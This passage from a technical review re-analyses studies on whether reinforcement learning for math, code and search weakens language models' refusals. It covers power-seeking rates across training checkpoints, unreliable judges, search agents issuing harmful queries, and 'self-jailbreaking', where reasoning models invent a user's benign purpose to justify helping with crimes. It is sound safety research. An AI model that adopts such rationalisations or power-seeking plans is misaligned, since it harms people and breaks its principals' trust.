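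These results show when a behavior that training doesn't target can change during a long run, but they don't directly measure harmful compliance. A model could become less inclined to scheme in these scenarios and still help more people build weapons. The table gives nine of the 16 checkpoints. Agreement is the share of tasks on which GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the same label.

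| Checkpoint | Power-seeking responses | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5 | 75.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 | 64.5% |
| RL step 100 | 36.8% | 26.3–48.7 | 63.2% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9 | 55.3% |
| RL step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 | 61.8% |
| RL step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1 | 64.5% |
| RL step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6 | 77.6% |
| RL step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0 | 82.9% |
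| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7 | 88.2% |

There is only weak evidence for the rise that the paper describes early in RL, before a decline. The paper's comparisons use the SFT model as the baseline, but RL started from the DPO model, which was already at 38.2%. The rate then stayed between 34% and 41% at every checkpoint up to step 450, except at step 200. A straight line fitted to the DPO model and the nine RL checkpoints up to step 450 gives no support for a rise, since it falls by 0.4 points per 100 steps, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

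The peak at step 200 is 35 tasks, six more than the DPO model's 29. The paper doesn't say how many tasks flipped in each direction between these two checkpoints. If as many flipped as between SFT and DPO (26), they would have split 16 to 10, and McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.33. Comparing the peak with the SFT model gives a p-value of 0.004. But this is the largest difference among 15 such comparisons, and its p-value is slightly above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. The rate was back at 38.2% by step 275.

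The decline is much better supported. Power-seeking responses fell from 29 tasks after DPO to 9 at the end. The p-value would be below 0.002 even in the case least favorable to a real decline, where the responses to all 29 tasks became safe and those to nine others became power-seeking. Almost all of the fall came after step 450, so a run stopped at step 250 would have shown a flat curve instead of a drop of more than 20 points.

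The 32-billion-parameter Think model also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after SFT. With no checkpoints in between, we can't tell whether its decline came late too, or how much of it came from RL.

### Problems with the judge and the length limit

The decline depends on one judge, GPT-4o, because Gemini appears to have flagged almost nothing. If Gemini had flagged nothing, the two judges would have agreed on exactly the tasks that GPT-4o didn't flag, and agreement would be 100% minus the power-seeking rate. The reported agreement matches that figure to the decimal at 10 of the 16 checkpoints and is within three tasks of it at the other six. This explains the high agreement at the end of training more simply than the paper's suggestion that the final outputs are easier to classify.

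The scores fit the same explanation. The average gap between the two judges' scores was 0.303 after SFT and 0.224 at the end, identical to GPT-4o's own average scores at those checkpoints. Gemini must have given scores close to zero almost everywhere, either because it was very lenient or because something went wrong in the scoring. Either way, its scores don't independently support the trend. The 55% agreement at step 200 is low mainly because GPT-4o flagged the most responses there.

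The limit of 1,024 tokens per response is a more serious problem, because OLMo 3's responses during RL averaged 14,628 tokens in one measurement. Responses to these scenarios are probably shorter than solutions to hard math problems, but the limit must still have cut off many of them during the reasoning. In those cases, GPT-4o scored only the start of the reasoning, without the answer.

The 1,024-token limit could have produced some of the decline in power-seeking plans. During the smaller Think model's run, responses became slightly shorter and then slowly longer. If later checkpoints spent more tokens restating the task before planning, fewer responses would have reached a power-seeking plan within the limit, even if the model eventually made the same plans. The timing fits, since the rate fell in the later part of the run. But the model already reasoned at length after SFT. If the limit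 cut off nearly every response at every checkpoint, a small increase in length would matter little, and the decline would reflect a real change in how the model starts to think about these tasks.

The paper doesn't report answer coverage (how many responses reached a final answer), which is needed to interpret any such curve. Repeating the test with the 32,768-token limit that the developers used in their own tests would settle the question. Until then, the curve is good evidence that GPT-4o's scores changed late in the run, but weaker evidence that the model's behavior changed.

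### When has a curve leveled off?

A curve that looks flat may only be noisy, so a useful definition of a plateau has two parts. The slope of the harmful-compliance rate between two stated training steps must be statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers must state the smallest slope they could have detected over that range. Without the second part, a study could find a plateau just by testing too few requests.

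For checkpoints at steps t₁, t₂ and so on, with average step t̄ and independent noise of size σ in each measured rate, the standard error of a fitted straight line's slope is

SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

A reasonable value for the smallest detectable slope is 2.8 × SE, because a study has an 80% chance of detecting a slope of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. Using more requests lowers SE by reducing σ. Spreading the checkpoints over a longer range helps just as much, because it increases the sum.

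Suppose a researcher tests 400 requests at each of steps 1,000, 1,250, 1,500, 1,750 and 2,000, and the model complies with about 10% of them each time. The standard error of each rate is 1.5 points, and the square root of the summed squared distances of the checkpoints from their mean step is about 791 steps. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope a standard error of 0.19 points per 100 steps, and the smallest detectable slope is 0.53 points per 100 steps. A flat result would rule out a drift of more than about 5 points over the 1,000 steps, but a rise from 10% to 13% could easily go unnoticed. Using the same requests at every checkpoint and analyzing them request by request would make smaller changes easier to detect.

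A plateau is also most informative when the rate still has room to move in both directions. Llama-8B's rate of 92% on one of Khattar and colleagues' jailbreak sets had little room to rise.

The power-seeking curve doesn't meet this definition at its end. The rate changes little between step 1,050 (18.4%) and step 1,375 (17.1%), but is lower in the final release, at 11.8%. If the final release is step 1,400, a line through the last four checkpoints falls by 1.3 points per 100 steps, with a margin of error of 1.7, so the slope is indistinguishable from zero. But with only 76 tasks, the test can detect only slopes of about 2.5 points per 100 steps or more, so the rate could still have been falling quickly.

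The 32-billion-parameter Think model has only one refusal measurement after step 750, which is too few to fit a slope to the later part of the run. Five checkpoints spread evenly over the last 800 steps would be enough for a good test. With WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful prompts, that test could detect a slope as small as about 0.45 points per 100 steps, roughly a seventh of the average rate of increase after step 750.

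## Do model size, RL algorithm and training task change the result?

Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of model size, RL algorithm or training task. Runs with models of different sizes usually also differ in length or in the strength of the KL penalty, and comparisons of algorithms and tasks have the same problem. Some are still informative. In two long GRPO runs by the same developer, an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model each lost six points on an average of safety tests. A much shorter PPO run from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point lost less than two points. The clearest effect of the training task is outside math and code, in models trained to search the web.

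### Size: 7 and 32 billion parameters

Cho and colleagues call the effect of model size slight, based on two GRPO math runs that started from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct models. The table converts their published rates into counts of harmful responses so that the four smaller prompt sets can be added together.

| Measure | 7 billion, before → after | 32 billion, before → after |
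|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts | 143 → 171 | 99 → 157 |
| Harmful responses to the other 418 prompts | 63 → 68 | 40 → 39 |
| Harmfulness score on BeaverTails (0–4) | 1.45 → 1.55 | 1.09 → 1.35 |

If we treat the two sets of responses as independent samples, the larger model's rise on BeaverTails is about 3.9 standard errors and the smaller model's is 1.7. The larger model's rise is clearly real, and the smaller model's might not be. But the two rises differ by only 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so chance could easily explain the gap. On the 0-to-4 score, the difference is about two standard errors, which is borderline. "Slight" is a fair description of the evidence that size matters, but not of the 32-billion-parameter model's rise.

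On the other four sets, the larger model gave 40 harmful responses before training and 39 after. The combined margin of error for these sets is about four points, so a rise as large as the one on BeaverTails would probably have shown up. This makes it more likely that training weakened refusals only for some of the harms that BeaverTails covers.

Cho and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.0001 for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger one. A stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point, so the difference in β can't explain why the larger model's rise was greater. Both penalties were very weak, so the difference may not have mattered at all. The lengths of the two runs, which they don't report, could matter more.

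The larger model also started out safer, and RLVR narrowed the gap between the two on BeaverTails from 4.4 points to 1.4. In the OLMo 3 Instruct pair, the smaller model was the one that refused more jailbreaks at the start and whose refusal rate then fell. With only two pairs, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that a model's starting refusal rate matters more than its size.

### Size: smaller and much larger models

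The results for small models don't suggest that size matters much. Attack success barely changed in four of the five models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) that Khattar and colleagues trained on contest math alone. The four models that Chen and colleagues trained on the Countdown puzzle also held steady on other tasks, and the two smallest did so even though their learning rate was 20 times as high. These results are mildly reassuring about small models, but a test of size would need the same learning rate throughout.

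The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) provides results for much larger models. It trained its Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models with SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on math problems and on instructions with constraints that a program can check. The model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B* lists average scores on six safety tests before and after the reinforcement learning for four runs, and *OLMo 2 0325 32B SFT* lists them for a fifth. Higher scores are better.

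| Model | RL algorithm | Safety, before → after RL | Change | MATH, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | PPO | 87.2 → 85.5 | −1.7 | 42.0 → 43.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B | PPO | 89.0 → 88.3 | −0.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 |
| Tulu 3 405B | Probably PPO | 85.5 → 86.7 | +1.2 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | GRPO | 87.2 → 81.2 | −6.0 | 42.0 → 47.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | GRPO | 91.9 → 85.9 | −6.0 | 46.8 → 49.7 |

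Larger models lost less safety in the three Tulu 3 runs, but each size was run only once, and changes of about a point could be noise. The evaluation software adds some uncertainty too. *OLMo 2 32B*, Ai2's announcement of that model, reports that a bug had affected the safety scores of the smaller OLMo 2 models when they first came out, so small differences between models that Ai2 tested at different times deserve little weight.

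The two GRPO runs don't fit the trend. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 32B and Tulu 3.1 8B in similar ways, and both lost six points, although OLMo 2 has four times as many parameters. Their base models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, but it counts against the idea that being larger protects a model from losing refusals.

Unlike any of Cho and colleagues' six runs, Tulu 3.1 8B both started RL with trained refusals and clearly improved at math, gaining 5.8 points on MATH and 5.7 on GSM8K. DPO had lowered its safety score from 93.1 to 87.2, and RL lowered it by as much again. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that RLVR can improve reasoning and leave guardrails intact. However, the safety score is an average of six tests, so we can't tell which of them fell, and the training included instruction following as well as math.

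### Algorithm: PPO and GRPO from the same checkpoint

Tulu 3 8B, trained with PPO, and Tulu 3.1 8B, trained with GRPO, started RL from the same DPO model, which makes them the best available comparison of the two algorithms. Safety fell 4.3 points more with GRPO. But the settings listed in Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B* differ from those of the newer model in much more than the algorithm.

| Setting | PPO (Tulu 3 8B) | GRPO (Tulu 3.1 8B) |
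|---|---|---|
| Graded responses | 100,000 | 1,474,560 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷, declining | 5 × 10⁻⁷, constant |

The GRPO run used nearly 15 times as many graded responses as the PPO run, with a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty, all of which should move a model further from its starting point. But safety fell by 1.7 points per 100,000 responses under PPO, compared with an average of 0.4 under GRPO, though the decline under GRPO may have been steeper early on.

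Both runs lost about one point of safety for each point they gained on MATH, which would make sense if the losses depended on how much the model had learned and not on the algorithm. The ratio varies across models, however. OLMo 2 32B lost about two points of safety per point gained, and Tulu 3 405B gained 7.4 points on MATH while its safety score rose.

Testing the GRPO model after about 130 steps, when it had produced its first 100,000 responses, would help separate the effect of run length from that of the algorithm. If its safety score were still near 85.5 then, the length of the run would probably have caused the later losses. Researchers could already plot safety across the whole GRPO run for OLMo 2 32B, because Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct* provides public weights from every 20th step.

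### Algorithm: GRPO and REINFORCE++

Cho and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE++ using two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rarely refused even before this training. The result depends on the judge. The first three columns of numbers give the HarmBench classifier's harmfulness rate, and the last three give the 0-to-4 harmfulness score.

| Prompt set | Start | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | Start | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
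|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.0% | 2.90 | 2.86 | 2.76 |
| Hate speech | 41.6% | 30.9% | 34.3% | 2.14 | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Divisive subjects | 50.0% | 39.7% | 40.0% | 2.57 | 2.39 | 2.43 |
| Physical danger | 76.0% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 2.91 | 3.02 | 2.91 |
| Older harmful questions | 52.0% | 48.6% | 32.0% | 2.72 | 2.76 | 2.61 |

On BeaverTails, the classifier labeled 14.6 percentage points fewer responses harmful after REINFORCE++ than after GRPO, a difference of nearly seven standard errors. The scores differed by only 0.1. For hate speech, REINFORCE++ lowered the rate and raised the score. Cho and colleagues concluded from the scores that the algorithms differed only slightly, but they would have found a large difference if they had compared the rates.

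The two judges measure different things. The classifier doesn't count vague or very short responses, so a modest loss of substance can change many of its labels from yes to no. The other judge gives a continuous score, which can still be high for a rambling attempt to help.

Most of the fall in harmful responses after REINFORCE++ probably came from weaker answers rather than refusals. The number of harmful responses to the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts fell by 246, but the average score fell by only 0.138, or about 0.56 per response that changed its label. A change from helping to refusing should lower the score much more. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gave harmful responses to only about 10% of these prompts, has an average score of 1.09, compared with 2.90 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If 246 responses had fallen from 2.90 to 1.09, the overall average would have fallen by about 0.45, more than three times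 the actual fall. This estimate assumes that other responses didn't become more harmful at the same time.

The math results fit this explanation. The REINFORCE++ model solved 57.8% of MATH500 problems, down from 63.6% before training, while the GRPO model solved 80.2%. A model that has become slightly worse at writing solutions may also have become worse at writing useful answers to harmful requests.

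The gap in math scores also shows that the two models are poorly matched. The GRPO model is a public release from SimpleRL-Zoo, and Cho and colleagues trained the REINFORCE++ model themselves. The two models went through separate runs with different training data, and one learned far more than the other, although Cho and colleagues say they varied only one factor in each comparison. The tests may have differed as well. With one response per prompt, a set of 100 prompts can only produce whole percentages. The REINFORCE++ model's rates are whole percentages, but the GRPO model's rates on the same sets are 78.4% and 48.6%. Perhaps the researchers sampled the public model several times or left out some of its responses.

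Cho and colleagues expected the algorithms to give similar results because both maximize the same objective and so have the same optimum. That argument applies only to runs that get close to the optimum. With β at 0.0001, the optimal model's odds of answering correctly are e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the starting model's, so it would solve practically every training problem that the starting model had any chance of solving. A model that gets worse at MATH500 is nowhere near the optimum, and two algorithms can produce quite different models before they reach it.

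### Algorithm: removing the KL penalty

Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the penalty. They trained their four instruct models with GRPO at a β of 0.05 and again at 0, on Countdown, general-knowledge questions and instructions with checkable constraints. The models learned about as much and forgot about as little without the penalty as with it, except for the Llama models trained on instructions, where the balance between learning and forgetting differed.

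For arithmetic puzzles, even a fairly strong penalty doesn't seem to be what preserves a model's other abilities. The evidence on refusals is indirect because the two safety tests appear only in a five-test average.

β may have mattered more in Ai2's runs. Tulu 3 and 3.1 are Llama models, and their training included instructions with checkable constraints, which is the combination where removing the penalty made a difference.

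Chen and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between their two smallest models before and after GRPO with the penalty, using 100 examples from the training task. On Countdown it was 70.6 for the Llama model and 34.9 for the Qwen model, while on the other two tasks it was never above 4.1. Yet accuracy on other tasks changed by less than a point after Countdown training, and the Llama model lost more accuracy after training on instructions, where its KL divergence was much lower. A large shift on math problems therefore need not mean a large shift on anything else, and a low KL divergence on the training problems is no evidence that refusals are intact.

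Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that multiplies each update by the raw reward instead of comparing the reward with a group average. On Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, and forgot nothing on average in either case. They conclude that the choice of algorithm mainly affects how much a model learns, while on-policy data prevents forgetting. Their instruction-following runs fit this conclusion less well. The same model gained about as much with REINFORCE (17.8 points) as with GRPO (18.4), but its average on the other tasks fell by 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO.

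### Task: arithmetic, knowledge and instructions

Those experiments also let us compare training tasks with the model, algorithm and β held fixed. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's average accuracy on tasks it was not trained on, after GRPO with a β of 0.05.

| Model | Trained on instructions | Trained on general knowledge | Trained on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | −1.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
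| Qwen, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | −3.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Only the Llama models trained on instructions lost more than a point. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the largest loss came entirely from the two safety tests. If it did, the score on each would have fallen by 8.5 points.

So the instructions, rather than the math, may have caused much of the safety loss in Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B. Khattar and colleagues also found that compliance rose when they added ordinary instructions to math training, although their voting reward didn't measure how well a model followed those instructions. Rerunning the Tulu 3.1 recipe on its math problems alone would test this directly.

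### Task: code and math

For code, the main comparison is between CodeR1 and the math model that Cho and colleagues trained. Both were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. After training, CodeR1 gave harmful responses to 14.9% of the BeaverTails prompts and the math model to 17.1%, a difference within sampling error. CodeR1's harmfulness score was 1.20 and the math model's was 1.55, a difference of more than six standard errors.

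The code model's score fell by 0.25 from the instruct model's 1.45, about as much as the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose. Cho and colleagues describe the code model's change as negligible, but the two changes should be judged the same way.

It's hard to know whether code training made the model safer, because the judges may treat code differently. The HarmBench classifier's instructions say a response to a programming request must contain code to count as harmful. A model that readily writes programs will meet that condition more often, which would raise the rate of responses classified as harmful. The other judge was trained to score conversations, and might give a harmful program a low score because it doesn't resemble harmful conversation. If both happened, the rate would stay level while the score fell, as they did here. Reading the responses the judges disagreed on would settle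 this quickly.

The pair is poorly matched in other ways. Cho and colleagues don't report CodeR1's β or how long it was trained. The math model was trained with the opening phrase of their test prompt, but CodeR1 may not have been. CodeR1's rates of 28.2% and 14.4% on sets of 100 prompts again aren't whole percentages, while the math model's are.

Of the OLMo 3 RL-Zero models, the one trained on code also gave fewer unsafe answers than the one trained on math, but neither had been trained to refuse harmful requests before RL. Nothing so far suggests that code training weakens refusals more than math training does, but the evidence is only one unmatched pair of each kind.

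### Task: searching the web

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruct models to use a search tool while answering factual questions, such as who won an election in the country where a certain politician's party operates. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who tested phrase matching.) A program compared the final answer with a stored one, and the model also earned partial reward for using the search and answer tags correctly. The training data contained no harmful requests, so apart from the subject and the search tool, this is the same kind of training as RLVR on math.

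The experiment is broader than most of those on math and code. It covers a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was trained once with every combination of RL algorithm (PPO or GRPO) and search system (Google or a local copy of Wikipedia), for a total of 16 runs.

A judge model rated how strongly each response refused a harmful request, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100. On ordinary prompts, the trained models scored about the same as the instruct models they came from (92.5 and 91.8 for Qwen, 97.1 and 96.2 for Llama). Trained models often refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime in question.

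Refusals weakened when the test conditions were altered to encourage early use of the search tool, and they weakened more in the trained models than in the instruct models. The largest effect was on the search queries, which became much more harmful when the judge rated them separately. This happened in both model families, at all four sizes and with both algorithms. Yang and colleagues checked the judge against two people on 100 requests and found close agreement. Where the people differed from the judge, they tended to rate the responses as less safe.

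The researchers tracked the effect in two of the models through 200 steps of GRPO. Accuracy on factual questions rose while the safety of the search queries fell. According to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning summary of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, the first signs of decline appeared at 50 steps. These measurements show change over the course of training, but they cover a related behavior under unusual conditions. For ordinary prompts, the researchers compared refusals only before and after training.

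GRPO made the queries more harmful than PPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so it more strongly rewards queries that copy the wording of the question. The difference could also come from the training settings. During training, the GRPO models could search up to four times per question and the PPO models only twice. The GRPO runs also sampled five responses per question, which may have given them more to learn from at each step. The cause is also uncertain for Ai2's models. GRPO came out worse than PPO in both comparisons, but the two algorithms got different amounts of training each time.

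A standard refusal test could miss a change like this if it judges only the final answers. Even with ordinary prompts, the trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it could search the web, although its refusal score was almost perfect.

Yang and colleagues leave open whether tools other than search have the same effect. This matters for math and code because developers often train models to run programs while they work on a problem. The researchers surveyed 13 methods for training models to use tools, and eight include code execution. A model trained that way could refuse in words and still run a harmful program, and the text-only tests that Cho, Khattar and Latif and their colleagues used would not detect it.

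## Why would a reward for correct answers preserve or weaken refusals?

Researchers have proposed reasons for both outcomes. Cho and colleagues derived a theorem under which RLVR preserves refusals, and Chen and colleagues argue that a model forgets little when it trains on its own answers. Others have found ways reasoning models come to help with requests they themselves label as harmful. An RLVR run contains no harmful requests, so neither argument for preservation shows directly how training affects the answers to them. Most of the evidence for erosion comes from models trained with SFT, which makes it weaker evidence about RLVR.

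### Reweighting answers by their reward

Cho and colleagues start from a single prompt. Each way the model might respond, which they call a token path, has a probability p₀ before training, a chance g of earning the reward, and a chance s of being safe. They assume that g and s stay fixed and that training changes only how often the model takes each path. For that one prompt, the RLVR objective is

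Σ q(r) · g(r) − β · Σ q(r) · ln(q(r) / p₀(r))

where r runs over the paths and q(r) is a path's probability in the trained model. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence.

Moving a little probability onto path r gains g(r) in reward and costs β · (ln(q(r) / p₀(r)) + 1) in penalty, per unit moved. At the best possible q, the net gain has to be equal for all paths, because otherwise shifting probability from one path to another would improve the objective. Solving for q gives

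q(r) = p₀(r) · w(r) / W, with w(r) = exp(g(r) / β)

where W is the average of w under the starting model. At its optimum, then, RLVR multiplies the probability of each path by a weight that depends only on the path's chance of success.

The average safety after training is the mean of s · w divided by the mean of w, both taken under the starting model. Subtracting the average safety before training leaves

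change in safety = Cov(s, w) / W

The covariance is negative if safe responses tend to earn less reward than unsafe ones, and zero if safety and reward are unrelated. Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but they prove an equality.

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 70% of the time and complies the other 30%, and β is 0.5. A response with a reward of 1 then has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39, and a response with a reward of 0 has a weight of 1.

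| Reward for complying | Reward for refusing | Refusal rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 24% |
| 0 | 1 | 95% |

When only compliance earns reward, the average weight is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.92, and refusal falls from 70% to 0.7 / 2.92 = 24%. The covariance formula gives the same drop of 46 percentage points, since −1.34 / 2.92 = −0.46.

A math checker would give a 0 to both a refusal and a set of harmful instructions, because neither contains a correct final answer, so the model's tendency to refuse would not change. Cho and colleagues treat this as the normal case for a well-designed reward, which is why they expect model size, algorithm and subject to make little difference to safety.

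### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem's prediction of no change applies only to harmful requests that are among the training prompts. Cho and colleagues average both the reward and the KL penalty over those prompts in their proof. A request outside the training set appears in neither term, so a model that always refuses it and a model that never does are equally good solutions. If developers added harmful requests to the training set and gave every response to them the same reward, the penalty would keep the model's answers to those requests unchanged.

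The proof also treats each prompt separately, as if a model could change its answers to algebra questions without changing anything else. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose that training on algebra strengthens a general tendency to start working on whatever the user asks, and that this lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 on every prompt. A 70% refusal rate would fall to 46%, even though complying with a harmful request never earned a reward. An equal shift the other way would raise the 70% rate to 86%. The theorem doesn't determine which of these will happen, if either does.

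That particular push may be weak, because an instruct model almost never refuses an algebra problem, so GRPO has few or no refusals to compare with the solutions. The same was true of the ordinary instructions that Khattar and colleagues mixed into math training. Narrower habits, such as the choice of a response's first word, could still carry over. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that when reasoning models respond to harmful requests, words like "Okay" and "Alright" rise toward the top of their predictions in the deep layers. Instruct models, by contrast, often begin a refusal with "I'm sorry". If openings that lead into a worked solution earn more reward on math, RLVR could make them more common everywhere. But the same rise occurred whether or not the model went on to give a harmful answer, so an agreeable first word doesn't determine whether it will.

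The theorem is also limited because it describes the end point of training, not an earlier step such as step 200. Cho and colleagues stopped their math runs from instruct models long before that end point.

GRPO also has a slightly different end point. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, derives a sequence of models in which each depends on the reference model, the previous model and the previous model's success rate. The success rate enters because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on how many answers are right. When 25% are right, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 2.31 instead of 1, which strengthens the reweighting in the same way as a smaller β. Under mild assumptions, the success rate settles at a value higher than the reference model's. These differences affect how strongly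 rewarded answers gain on unrewarded ones, but they don't change the prediction for a prompt on which every answer earns the same reward.

For prompts where safety and reward are related, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case limit. If training multiplies a path's probability by ρ, safety can't change by more than the square root of the average of (ρ − 1)² under the starting model. To see how much protection this gives, take a prompt on which the starting model succeeds with probability p, let each path earn either 0 or 1, and let β shrink toward zero. The optimal model then writes only successful answers, so ρ is 1/p for those and 0 for the rest, and the limit becomes

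√(1/p − 1)

At a success rate of 90%, safety could still change by up to 33 points, and at 80% by up to 50. At 50% or below, the limit is at least 100 points, the largest change possible, so the bound gives no information about problems that are often the most worth training on. Measuring safety from its average before applying the same inequality would halve the limit and make it informative down to a success rate of 20%. Even then, the bound would apply only to the safety of answers to the training problems, which don't include harmful requests.

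### Training on the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues give a different explanation, in which the source of the training data matters more than the reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by substitution 30% of the time, solves it with a graph 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the right ones, the model ends up using substitution about 97% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is 1.2. If SFT trains the model on a teacher's graphical solutions until it writes nothing else, the divergence is 4.6. Both models now solve the problem every time, but SFT changed the model much more.

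In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue from this difference that RL tends toward the solutions to a new task that are closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems using many different training settings. Under GRPO, average performance on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level as math accuracy rose, while under SFT even small math gains came with a sharp drop on those benchmarks.

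The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, with an R² of 0.71 in the language models and 0.96 in a small image classifier, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. For the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues could also work out which correct labels required the least change, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. If that holds for language models, RL protects old abilities because of the answers the model ends up giving, and SFT on well-chosen answers could do the same. But none of the six benchmarks measures refusal.

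The link to KL divergence was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, with a correlation of 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on its own answers to general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0 but a 14-point loss on other tasks, while GRPO on arithmetic puzzles produced far larger divergences with almost no loss. But divergences from different tasks may not be comparable, since longer answers can diverge more.

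### The two-mode simulation and its exception

To explain why on-policy data would help, Chen and colleagues replace the language model with a probability curve on a number line. The curve has two humps: the old mode, which stands for what the model already knows, and the new mode, which stands for the task it has to learn. At the start, 75% of the probability is in a hump centered at −3.5 and the rest is in a hump at 0.5. The target curve has humps at −3 and 3.5.

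The simulated SFT trains on samples from the target's new hump, while the simulated RL trains on samples from the current model. Both stop once their overlap with the new hump has risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. By then, SFT has lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old hump and RL has lost almost none. SFT stretches the model toward the new data and takes probability from the old hump to cover it, whereas RL moves the model's nearer hump toward the new one.

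If the model starts with a single hump, RL forgets more than SFT instead of less. For the same gain, RL loses 0.70 of its overlap with the old hump, while SFT loses 0.64. Even with two humps, RL begins to forget when the new hump has to move farther.

This exception matters for refusals because of how the simulation handles shared parameters. In the two-hump model, each hump has its own position and width, so moving one doesn't change the other's position or width. They share only the division of probability between them. In the one-hump model, everything is shared, and on-policy data gives no protection. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-hump case because they have many modes. That is plausible for math and refusal, which look like very different behaviors, but the simulation assumes this separation and can't show that it exists in real models. Like the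 reweighting theorem, it leaves out the weights that the two behaviors share.

Their experiments on real models are better evidence. They fine-tuned the two smallest models on correct puzzle solutions the models had written before training began. Average accuracy on other tasks fell by 25.3 points in the Llama model and 19.5 in the Qwen model, compared with changes of less than a point under GRPO. A model can therefore forget even when it trains on its own data, if it wrote that data before training began. When the Qwen models wrote new solutions at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared, at least for instruction following and general knowledge. Since removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of the GRPO runs, fresh data best explains these results.

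In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems, one with GRPO and two with SFT on a larger model's solutions. They then measured how far training had moved each version's average internal representation.

| Training | Shift on math inputs | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on inputs that need little reasoning | Accuracy on those last inputs |
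|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 45.7% |
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
| SFT, teacher thinks first | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT, teacher answers directly | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |

GRPO moved the representations least in every column. But on inputs that need little reasoning, such as everyday questions, its shift was almost as large as the shift from SFT with a thinking teacher. Harmful requests are probably more like these inputs than like math problems. Two shifts of nearly the same size had opposite effects on accuracy, so a small internal shift is weak evidence that refusals have survived. The starting model was also a base model, so it had no trained refusals to preserve.

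On-policy data doesn't protect every safe behavior. Yang and colleagues also trained models on their own outputs, in this case to search the web, and the models' search queries still became more harmful.

### Inventing a reason to comply

A model can also keep its ability to recognize harmful requests but invent reasons to answer them. *Self-Jailbreaking*, by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, describes this pattern in models trained to reason about math, science or code. When asked how to steal credit card data from a store's customers, one model first notes that this is a serious crime. It then helps, supposing that the user might be a security professional testing the store's defenses, though the user never suggested this. In other cases, models decide that the question must be hypothetical, the answer could do some good, or the act may be legal where the user lives.

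Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models on StrongREJECT's direct requests. The reasoning models gave harmful answers between 60% and 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the baseline models. The reasoning behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers contained at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, according to labels from GPT-5 that agreed well with the researchers' own. An answer counted as harmful if it gave one useful detail, even if most of it was unhelpful, so a cautious but wordy model would look worse on this test than on most others.

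The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Three of the models also classified the same requests as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy when asked to do only that.

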